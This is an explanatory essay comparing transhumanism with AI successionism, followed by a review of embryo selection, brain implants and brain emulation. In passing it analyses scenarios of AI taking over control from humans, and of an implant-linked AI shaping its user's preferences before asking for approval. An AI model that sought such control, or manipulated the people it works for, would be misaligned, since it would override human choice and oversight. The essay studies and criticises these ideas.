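# Transhumanism and AI successionism: should advanced intelligence change humanity or replace it?

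## What transhumanists and successionists claim

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits, by slowing or ending ageing, thinking faster, and perhaps leaving the body behind. AI successionism is the view that artificial minds should, or may acceptably, take over from humanity in steering the future or living in it. The name comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The two views are easily mistaken for milder and stronger versions of one doctrine, because adherents of both look forward to beings far more capable than anyone now alive and often attend the same events.

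Transhumanists and successionists answer different questions about the far future. Transhumanists mostly address whether later beings have to develop out of humans or may be built from scratch, and they want people to become something more. Successionists mostly address who should exist and who should make the decisions, and many of them do not mind if those beings have no human ancestry.

Transhumanists make two separate claims, that people have a right to modify themselves and that humanity should use technology to overcome its limits. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg defended the first in a 2001 essay on morphological freedom, the right to modify oneself as one likes. He derived it from the bodily autonomy that most people already grant to, say, a disabled person who declines corrective surgery. The usual text for the second claim is the Transhumanist Declaration of 1998. According to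 The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, about 20 scientists and writers issued it. They started from the premise that humanity has realised little of its potential, and they called for technology to overcome ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and our confinement to Earth. They also wanted individuals to choose for themselves whether to enhance. A principle of free choice does not settle whether a person who declines enhancement could still live well among people who accept it.

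Human enhancement could eventually produce posthumans, beings with at least one capacity far beyond what any present human can reach. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher behind that definition, described such a life in a 2006 essay in which you have just turned 170, feel stronger than ever, and have invented art forms that draw on mental capacities nobody has today. That person was once an ordinary human, but an AI that never had a body or a childhood could also meet the definition. This causes a good deal of confusion, because people who say that posthumans should inherit the future may mean either their own older selves or a machine.

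Transhumanists describe several ways to change humanity. Biological enhancement improves the existing body. Merging joins a human mind to AI, through brain implants or other close coupling, so that the two act as one agent. Uploading, also called whole brain emulation, runs a working copy of a particular brain on a computer.

### Steering the future and living in it

"Succession" can mean two things. In control succession, AIs rather than humans make the decisions that shape the future, though humans may still exist. In experiential succession, AIs rather than humans are the beings whose experiences give the future its value, and humans may be gone.

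Control succession comes in degrees. Governments could give AI systems much of the work that civil servants now do, and if the systems proved harder to bribe than the officials, few people would call the result the end of human rule. At the other extreme, humans would no longer choose or judge anything of consequence, in politics or even in their own lives, because AI systems would do it for them on their own initiative. In a November 2026 post, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, separates governance by AI, which he considers a terrible idea, from AI doing whole tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which his view is mixed. The blogger thezvi quotes the post in full in *Being Against Handoverism*. The separation is sensible, but it doesn't settle the cases in between. If AI systems ran the companies, did the research and built the next AI systems,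 people could keep every formal power and have little left to decide.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) uses the name "handoverism" for a voluntary form of control succession in which people live on in comfort and entrust humanity's direction to AI. Her main example is Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following in Silicon Valley. He wrote that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it had the goals they had hoped to give it, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity.

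Experiential succession depends on a further premise, that AIs can have experiences. An experiential successionist has to hold that AIs are or will be moral patients (beings whose interests count morally for their own sake) and that their lives could make a world without humans worth having. If AIs cannot have experiences, a universe full of machines would contain nobody for whom anything went well or badly. A control successionist can stay neutral on this question, since a machine with no experiences might still run a civilisation in which humans flourish. The reverse is also possible in principle, with humans keeping final control over a world in which nearly all the happiness belonged to digital minds.

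Expecting succession is different from approving of it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes a common and mostly unspoken assumption in the AI industry that human primacy will end. He gives the views in the essay as his own, not the company's. The essay grew out of a lecture at Harvard, where, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable but do not agree that it is good. An engineer or researcher at one of the big laboratories told Teslo that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other. Someone who predicts control succession with that kind of resignation becomes a successionist only when he says that it would be all right.

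### Becoming something else, or building something else

Descent separates most transhumanists from most successionists. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024), a chapter that compares transhumanism with neighbouring schools, describes the transhumanist picture as a single scale on which apes became human and humans will become posthuman, remaining the same kind of thing at each stage.

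Psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at one time to a person at another, is one candidate for what has to carry over for something to remain the same. An upload might have this continuity with the person whose brain it copies, but a newly trained AI has it with nobody. A looser tie is value transmission, the passing of goals, and ways of revising them, from one generation or kind of mind to the next. Parents pass values to their children imperfectly, and people who build AIs might pass values to them too. Transmission can fail through value drift, in which the values of a lineage or society change in ways nobody chose on reflection. It can also go too far and produce value lock-in, in which one set of values is fixed so firmly that later generations cannot revise it. Neither tie obviously depends on biology, which makes it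 hard to distinguish a descendant from a replacement.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and persistent critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, thinks the boundary between transhumanism and AI successionism matters less than people suppose. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres objects that the label hides a shared aim. Many people who reject AI successionism, Torres argues, still want posthumans to supplant the biological species, but they want these posthumans to be transformed human beings. AI successionists are content with machines that displace us as an invasive species displaces native ones. On this account, the two camps disagree about which kind of replacement is best, and a journalist who writes only about AI successionists leaves readers thinking that the other camp wants humanity to stay.

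Torres breaks the shared programme into two steps. People first create or become a posthuman species, which then replaces humanity. Someone who accepts both steps holds the replacement view. Someone who accepts the new species but wants biological humans to carry on holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. In that outcome, humans would live alongside posthumans or AIs, with resources and protection, but Torres does not believe it would last.

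The objection is a strong one against assuming that any plan to "merge" with machines must be safe for humanity. If every living person uploaded, *Homo sapiens* would be just as absent as if AIs had pushed it aside. The evidence for a shared aim is weaker. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that people will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and Amodei, who wrote that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Neither expresses a wish in those statements for the biological species to end, and Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres's conclusion therefore depends on a forecast that posthumans would find ordinary humans useless and in the way. That forecast may be good, but it doesn't establish what Altman or Amodei wants.

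Uploading and replacement may also differ in what happens to individuals. A person who chooses to upload and survives loses a body, while a person whom an AI displaces loses everything. Torres would probably answer that nobody survives an upload. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who considers pressing the upload button an expensive form of suicide, and adds that a program can run in two copies while a self cannot. If nobody survives an upload, uploading and replacement have nearly the same result, but otherwise they differ enormously.

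### Where the ideas came from

Transhumanists often claim the humanist Giovanni Pico della Mirandola as a forerunner. In his *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, printed in 1496, God tells mankind that it alone has no fixed nature and may shape itself into the form it prefers. Transhumanists take this to mean that changing ourselves is the most human thing we do.

The idea that machines might succeed us is newer. Its first famous statement was a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", which the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. Butler applied Darwin's new theory to machinery, concluded that people were creating their own successors, and recommended war to the death against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

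The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its modern name in his 1957 essay "Transhumanism". He wanted a word for the belief that the human species could deliberately transcend itself as a whole, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Later transhumanists kept the goal of transcendence but cared much less about remaining human. The philosopher Max More wrote in 2013 that we owe no allegiance to human nature, which he called "just one point along an evolutionary pathway".

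The roboticist Hans Moravec described both futures in *Mind Children* (1988). He explained how a surgeon might move a patient's mind into a computer, and he also welcomed intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" and that the future belongs to "the children of our minds". The word "children" matters because it presents something that engineers built as a descendant. Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, has since gone further and called succession to AI inevitable.

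Transhumanism took shape as a distinct school in the 1980s and had its own organisations in the 1990s, among them the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association, which took the name Humanity+ in 2008. Bostrom's "Transhumanist Values" (2003) set out the movement's position in sober academic terms. Its core value is the opportunity to explore posthuman ways of being, under conditions that include global security and wide access to the technology. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, later wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and not because we are *Homo sapiens*. Ord was writing about people who transform themselves, but his reasoning can easily lead to successionism. If the capacity to flourish is what matters, a transhumanist needs a further reason why those who flourish should descend from us.

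### Who holds these views now

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk had the argument that made the subject famous. According to Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026), Page thought that people should let digital minds take over, Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the argument, published a similar account in *Life 3.0* (2017). The story relies on other people's memories of a conversation, so it is better evidence that Page made the accusation than of exactly what he believed. He may have wanted humans gone, or he may only have thought it wrong to suppress digital minds.

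Eleven years later, many readers thought Musk had changed sides when he posted on 5 October 2026 that propagating superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, concluded that Musk, the richest man in the world, was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear, and Ball wrote that Musk had claimed we are building a successor species. Teslo writes more cautiously that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility.

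All of that is inference. Musk said what would count as success for a bootloader, but he did not say that humans should die out or what would happen to them after the launch. The metaphor does suggest obsolescence, but Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that Musk had also recently repeated an old prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors" once superintelligence arrives, which implies that they survive. Together, the two remarks fit control succession better than extinction, and they may describe what he expects more than what he wants.

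In 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the technology investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated long enough for Douthat to remark on it. Asked more plainly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he wants people to be able to change their heart, mind and whole body. He also said he would rather keep his body than be uploaded. However one interprets his hesitation, these answers make him a biological transhumanist.

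Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, openly argues that humanity should willingly hand the future to an AI if it is valuable enough. He coined the term "worthy successor" for such an AI and organises symposia on the idea, including one in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025 and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Samuel attended the New York event on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Faggella asked the audience there whether humanity is really the best carrier for the flame of consciousness, and they applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to stay a tool.

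Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed with each other. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted to have AI merge humans with itself and then direct both its own evolution and ours, and he accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because the AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would in some sense live on. His argument rests on cultural inheritance and would apply even if the AIs felt nothing, which puts him at odds with Faggella's talk of consciousness.

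The following accounts of how common this view is are impressions, and none is based on a survey. Samuel thinks the view is not fringe, and she notes guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, though attendance is weak evidence, as Carson's presence shows. She also points to effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, whose founder Guillaume Verdon has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon's position is clear, but it is much less informative that the investor Marc Andreessen listed the movement's thinkers among his "patron saints", or that Altman once boasted to Verdon that Verdon could not "outaccelerate" him. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. Teslo has overheard similar talk but does not think the position is popular.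 Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, relays a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price on the industry's "cheerful apocalyptics", but the article itself claims only that some of them are "pretty okay" with the prospect, which is much weaker than the headline.

Control succession is more actively disputed, and here too critics accuse people of supporting more than they have publicly endorsed. Mills, relying partly on unnamed sources, reports that some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She quotes Amodei as saying that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over". Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a handover of society to AI, and Altman said that he wants people to have agency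 over the future. Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he called the charge absurd and insisted that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. thezvi compared the denial with Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent. He objects instead that company leaders across the industry disown a handover while building systems that would make one hard to avoid, and that they have no worked-out alternative.

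Classical humanism, an older position, opposes all of these. Classical humanists hold that people have the ability and responsibility to flourish by their own efforts, and they value human beings much as they are now. In his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo writes of a duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel describes this response as, in practice, using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She finds it an insufficient guide because humans have always changed themselves, for example by adopting a farmed diet that reshaped our jaws. The table gives each position in its typical form, though many people hold views from more than one row.

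| Position | Who should live in the future? | Who should steer it? | Must later beings develop out of us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical humanist | Humans much as they are now | Humans | Yes, as children do |
| Transhumanist | Enhanced humans and the posthumans they become, with or without unenhanced humans beside them | Humans, then the posthumans who grew out of them | Yes, in most versions |
| Control successionist | Humans may well live on | AIs | No |
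| Experiential successionist | AIs with experiences of their own; humans may be gone | Usually AIs, though the view does not require it | No |

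## Enhancement, merging and uploading: how humans might become posthuman

Transhumanist hopes depend on technology that can change a living person or that person's children. Researchers are pursuing this by selecting embryos for their genes, connecting brains to computers and trying to copy brains into software. By late 2026 none of these had given anyone abilities far beyond the present human range. All three are advancing more slowly than AI, which complicates any plan for humans to become posthuman before machines overtake them.

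### Choosing embryos

At present, genetic enhancement mostly means embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads their DNA. No single gene has much effect on a trait like intelligence, so the laboratory adds up the tiny effects of thousands of variants, which geneticists have estimated by comparing large numbers of adults. The parents then choose the embryo with the best total, called a polygenic score. Selection doesn't change an embryo's DNA, so parents can only choose among the embryos they have.

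The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how widely their scores differ. The best of ten typically lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the average of the ten. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and roughly half of the genetic variation in a population occurs within families. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, siblings' scores should therefore vary by about 15 × √(R²/2) points. Multiplying the two gives the gain from choosing one embryo in ten:

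gain ≈ 1.54 × 15 × √(R²/2)

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed that siblings' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then gain about 11.5 points over the average, and choosing from a hundred would add only about 7 more. They expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over 50 years, and larger ones to build up over several generations.

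Their assumption was generous. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used data from 2016 and 2017 suggesting that common variants explain about a third of the variation in intelligence, and estimated a gain of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. That is an upper bound, because it assumes geneticists know each variant's exact effect. In 2019, Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues did a similar calculation with the scores then available and found a gain of about 2.5 points.

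All of these figures come from models. The oldest children whose parents chose them by polygenic score are only about six, so nobody can yet measure their adult intelligence. The closest thing to a direct test is a study of height, in which Karavani's team looked at 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them. For disease, USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized* describes a study that compared choosing among ten embryos by score with choosing at random. In most cases the reduction in risk was very small and highly uncertain. Companies still sell embryo selection, and by 2025 at least two American start-ups, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were offering to predict intelligence.

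Even the 11.5-point gain estimated in 2014 would leave a child well inside the ordinary human range. Larger gains would require repeated rounds of selection, and each round normally has to wait for the chosen child to grow up and have children. Shulman and Bostrom discussed avoiding that wait through iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm and breed several generations in a dish. They thought five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add as much as 65 points. Researchers have raised mice from eggs and sperm made this way, but human eggs and sperm have proved much harder to make, and the 65-point figure is an extrapolation far outside any data. Without iterated selection, parents choosing an embryo in 2026 would get only one round, and their child would become a working adult around 2050.

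### Joining a brain to a machine

A brain implant can change someone who is already an adult. Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses, which a nearby electrode can pick up. Software learns which patterns of pulses accompany an attempt to move a hand or say a word, and converts them into cursor movements or text. In Neuralink's version, surgeons place a device in the skull and a robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain.

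Implants can also write information, by stimulating neurons so that the patient perceives something. Cochlear implants have restored hearing this way for decades. Artificial vision has been less successful. Zheng and Meister (2024) noted in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that every patient with an older retinal implant remained legally blind, and that the main manufacturers had gone out of business. Results were more encouraging in a 2025 trial of a newer device, PRIMA, where 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year could read substantially more of an eye chart. These devices restore lost senses, but no implant has written a fact or a skill into anyone's brain.

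In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why writing a skill into a brain would be hard even with perfect electrodes. A pianist's ability depends on the shape of her hands, the way her muscles respond and years of correcting her own errors. Copying the activity of her cortex into someone else would work only if that person's body matched hers. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to write in.

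The trials are small and medical. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who uses his implant to move a cursor. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company said in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants and that American regulators had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a paralysing disease, may be eligible. Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and the implant remains experimental. Synchron, a rival whose device reaches the brain through a blood vessel, had implanted it in ten people by 2025.

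Merge Labs is closer to the transhumanist idea, at least in its ambitions. Altman helped found it, and *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a sceptical blog post, reports that OpenAI led an investment in it in January 2026. The company says it wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting electrodes into brain tissue. This is a research plan, and it is largely unclear from it when a healthy person might have a reason to use the technology.

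Current implants are also slower than ordinary speech. Zheng and Meister cite one that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute. A team in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute in 2023. A comfortable speaking pace is about 160. Decoding 62 words a minute can change the life of someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already talk faster than that without brain surgery.

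### Why Altman and Musk want to merge

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all arrive unless we destroy ourselves first. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, because only one can be. People should therefore want a single team whose members all care about each other. Otherwise, he wrote, humans will serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what we do and search engines determine what we think.

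The weak step in Altman's argument is from conflict to merging. An implant improves communication, but two governments that communicate well can still want the same territory. Altman may mean something stronger, that if AI became part of us there would be no separate AI to fight. But that would require every powerful AI to be attached to a person. A company could still build an unattached AI, which would be cheaper because it would need no surgery and would never have to wait for a human. Altman also says the merge might consist of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot, which would not remove a rival AI.

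*Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on Dean Ball's blog, gives a different reason for merging. It argues that without some "accelerated fusion of man and machine", people will find it hard to keep their collective grasp on a world full of advanced AI. This argument doesn't depend on a war between species, but it works only if the fusion increases how much a person can understand, so it faces the same difficulty as Musk's.

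Musk's argument is about bandwidth, the amount of information that can pass between a person and a machine per second. He has said that people need a high-bandwidth connection to the brain to be "symbiotic with AI", and that communicating through fingers is too slow. He assumes that people form thoughts much faster than their hands can express them.

Zheng and Meister tested that assumption by estimating how many bits of information a person's behaviour carries. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A very good typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about one bit, and the typist's output is 10 bits a second. Someone speaking at a comfortable pace produces about 13.

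Finger speed might still be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for a task that separates thinking from moving. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and then solve it from memory. There are about 2⁶⁵ possible scrambles, and one record-holder memorized his in about 5.5 seconds. That is nearly 12 bits a second, and it depends little on how fast the hands move. The sense organs gather something like a billion bits a second, and Zheng and Meister admit that nobody knows why so little gets through. They predicted that Musk, with his electrodes implanted, would communicate at about 10 bits a second and could just as well use a telephone.

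*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the exact number contested and cites about 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages, and 28 to 45 for reading. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, accepts a ceiling of about 50 across many kinds of task. He runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants, so he has little reason to set the ceiling low. The differences hardly matter for Musk's purposes, because even 50 bits a second is a two-millionth of the speed of an ordinary 100-megabit home internet connection.

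A better objection is that all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and the brain might produce plans or meanings faster than the body can express them. Jiang accepts that this is an open empirical question but doubts that the brain is faster by orders of magnitude, because it evolved to control the body at roughly the speed at which the body moves. More electrodes will certainly collect more neural data, but much of it consists of words the person considered and rejected, or actions they prepared and then cancelled. Somebody still has to go through the slow process of deciding which of these the person means to express.

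The cubing result and Jiang's argument make Musk's version of merging look unpromising. Implants will probably get faster and may one day beat typing, especially if software predicts what the user wants. But measurements so far indicate that the person limits the rate of communication, and a faster implant would not raise that limit.

### Copying a brain

Uploading would avoid this limit by moving the whole mind onto faster hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey, describes the work in stages. Researchers first record a living brain's activity to learn how its neurons behave. After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its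 mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, programmers build a model with the same connections, adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity, and attach it to a real or virtual body.

The survey separates emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on your diary might write like you, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory you never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it didn't. This distinction counts against the claim, made by the AI researcher at Faggella's New York symposium, that the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text, at least if he meant the minds of particular people.

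| Brain | Neurons | Mapped so far | Working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | The whole brain, and since 2026 the whole nervous system | A simplified brain in a virtual body, with no learning |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, out of roughly 500 for the whole brain | No emulation of the whole brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, out of roughly 1.2 million for the whole brain | Very simplified models near human scale, none of a particular person |

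Brain mapping has had its greatest success with the fly. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, of the fly's entire nervous system. The best mouse map, from the MICrONS project in 2025, covers some 200,000 cells and half a billion connections in a piece of cortex the size of a grain of sand. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos, and maps that combine wiring with activity are very rare. No one has recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single pulses in any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

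In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have gone further by uploading a fruit fly. Its co-founder Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with 91 per cent behavioural accuracy, though the announcement doesn't explain how the company measured that. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and eats. Andregg extrapolated from the fly to humans, predicting that people will be able to upload themselves, run faster than real time and so keep up with AI.

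Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model contains about 140,000 highly simplified neurons wired according to a fly's connectome. A handful of its output neurons control when the virtual body turns, walks or feeds, while a living fly has more than a thousand such neurons. The team set the strength of the links between these outputs and the body partly by hand. Separate software, trained to imitate walking flies, produces the leg movements, so some of what looks most lifelike on video does not come from the brain model. The signals from the eyes have almost no effect on what the fly does. The simulated fly has no hunger or hormones and cannot learn. Eon's engineers say the work does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. The work is a real advance in connecting a brain model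 to a body, but calling the result an "uploaded animal" is a big overstatement.

The inability to learn is probably the most serious gap. A living brain constantly changes its connections, and those changes depend on chemistry that an electron microscope doesn't show. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that an emulation with fixed connections might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then fail, because it couldn't form new memories. One with slightly wrong rules for learning might slowly drift from the original person, much as long-term use of a drug can alter someone's mood and personality. Neuroscientists can't easily find the right rules because the methods that show individual connections destroy the tissue and provide only one snapshot.

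Scale is the other obstacle. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 microscopes for about five years. Correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. For a human brain, the LessWrong post estimates that imaging would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion with present electron microscopes, or perhaps $4 billion with a newer technique that swells the tissue so that cheaper microscopes can resolve it. Running the copy in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the advanced chips that AI companies use. The post's calculations were done with a lot of help from an AI model and are good only to an order of magnitude. Still, they cast doubt on Andregg's picture of people who upload and then outpace AI, because the first upload would need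 a large data centre just to think at normal speed.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary by Zanichelli and colleagues (2025), reports that the price of mapping one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. AI now does much of the tracing. The summary suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human project would need more than $10 billion, and the summary puts its start about a decade or more away. The first person scanned would also have to accept the destruction of their brain without knowing whether the copy would be the same person.

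### The problem of speed

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter measure that requires the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time.

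A human generation takes 25 to 30 years, which is enough time for 75 to 90 such doublings. The trend surely won't last nearly that long, and METR says its tasks already can't measure the best models reliably. But if it lasts only two more years, the tasks AI can complete will become 64 times longer, while a child from an embryo chosen today will have just learned to walk. This shows that AI developers can make and test many new generations of their product before geneticists see the results of one. It doesn't show how much cleverer machines will be than enhanced children, because task length and IQ are different kinds of quantity.

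Implants have a different problem. A merged person might stay connected to the most advanced AI by replacing the machine half every few months, but the human half would stay the same. The faster AI improves, the smaller the human share of their combined ability becomes.

Software minds could in principle be upgraded as fast as other software, but the LessWrong post's author thinks human emulation is very unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The author expects such AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Even if it arrived tomorrow and took over all the research, the author estimates that a human upload would take at least another six months, and more likely over a year, because someone would still have to grow neurons, scan mice and process tissue.

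This reverses the order that many transhumanists have in mind. Andregg offers uploading as an alternative to hoping that a few companies' AI systems turn out to share our values. But if advanced AI has to do most of the work of inventing uploading, people will have to trust the AI before any of them can upload. According to Torres, Silicon Valley's actual plan is to build an aligned superintelligence that then lets its makers merge and upload. The main alternative is to slow AI down until enhancement catches up, which would take decades for embryo selection.

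### Enhanced human or successor?

Suppose merging works anyway. A lawyer has an implant connected to an AI that reads the documents, drafts the argument and anticipates the objections. A conclusion appears in her mind that feels like her own idea, and she approves it. The AI has done nearly all the work, and it is hard to say whether she is an enhanced human or the human component of something else.

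The share of the work a person does is a poor guide to whether she has been replaced. The head of a large company does a tiny fraction of its work, and nobody thinks that her staff have succeeded her. She remains in charge as long as she sets the company's aims and can refuse what her staff propose. People have also long relied on devices. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* mentions stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants, then distinguishes technology that enhances humanity as humanity from technology that would turn us into something completely different. That distinction is clear enough for the article's main example, uploaded minds with no bodies, but it is much less help with the lawyer, whose body and brain are intact.

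Control is a better test, and human bandwidth limits it. At 10 bits a second, a person can choose among about a thousand options each second. That is enough to approve a legal strategy or veto a war, but far too little to check millions of small decisions made at machine speed. A merged mind can therefore wait for its human half and fall behind unmerged AI, or it can act first and leave the human half to set general policy. Musk wanted the human to keep up, and neither option achieves this.

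Setting general policy might be enough, as it is for a good chief executive, depending on who draws up the options and whether the machine can influence what the human wants. Altman wrote in 2017 that he had become "extremely addicted to the internet" and found it very hard to resist what its algorithms pushed him to do, and those algorithms reached him only through a screen. An implant that can write signals to the brain as well as read them could shape its owner's preference and then prompt the owner to approve it.

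One test is whether the human-machine pair would act differently if the human wanted something else. If it would, the person is still in control and "enhanced human" seems a fair description. If its behaviour would barely change, control has passed to the machine, even though a living human is part of the agent. She might still be the only one of the two with any experiences. In that case there has been control succession without experiential succession, and her life is still a human life, though perhaps a rather passive one.

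### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or close to what humans can already reach. He thinks people should not want radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond those levels. By his definitions, embryo selection as it exists today is moderate, while uploading and any merging that kept pace with AI would be radical.

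Agar argues mainly that more of a good capacity isn't always better for the person who has it. If you only need to travel 42 kilometres, running faster is better, and driving is better still. But we also value running a marathon for its own sake, and that value depends on human limits. We can imagine the effort of an elite runner who takes a little over two hours, because we know what it is to be tired. If someone with rebuilt legs covered the distance in a few minutes, we couldn't share the experience and might not care about it. Agar thinks the same is true of friendships, projects and intellectual achievements. A radically enhanced person would probably lose interest in much of what she loves now, so she has a reason now not to want that life, however well it would go.

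He adds that we can often get the practical benefits without changing ourselves, by building better tools and keeping them outside our heads. Zheng and Meister's advice to use a telephone fits this point. A doctor who wants a more accurate diagnosis, for example, can consult a machine.

Transhumanists reply that Agar is judging posthuman life as a human, and no human could appreciate it. Bostrom has compared us to chimpanzees, who can't know what they are missing in music or philosophy. People also lose most of what they loved at five as they grow up, but hardly anyone thinks that children should therefore stay as they are. In 2006, Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a reversal test for people who oppose raising some human capacity. They ask whether lowering it would be good instead. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present level is the right one, and may simply be attached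 to the status quo.

The reversal test works well against anyone who thinks human intelligence is at an objective optimum, but Agar instead thinks the present level matters to us because our attachments formed around it, much as your family matters to you without being the best in the world. The comparison with childhood is a stronger reply because it shows that people can reasonably welcome a change that will alter what they care about. Agar can answer that children grow into a life that the adults around them already share and can vouch for, whereas the first posthumans would have nobody to vouch for theirs. That seems to me a good reason to go slowly and in small steps, but not a reason to never become posthuman, because each generation could vouch for the next step.

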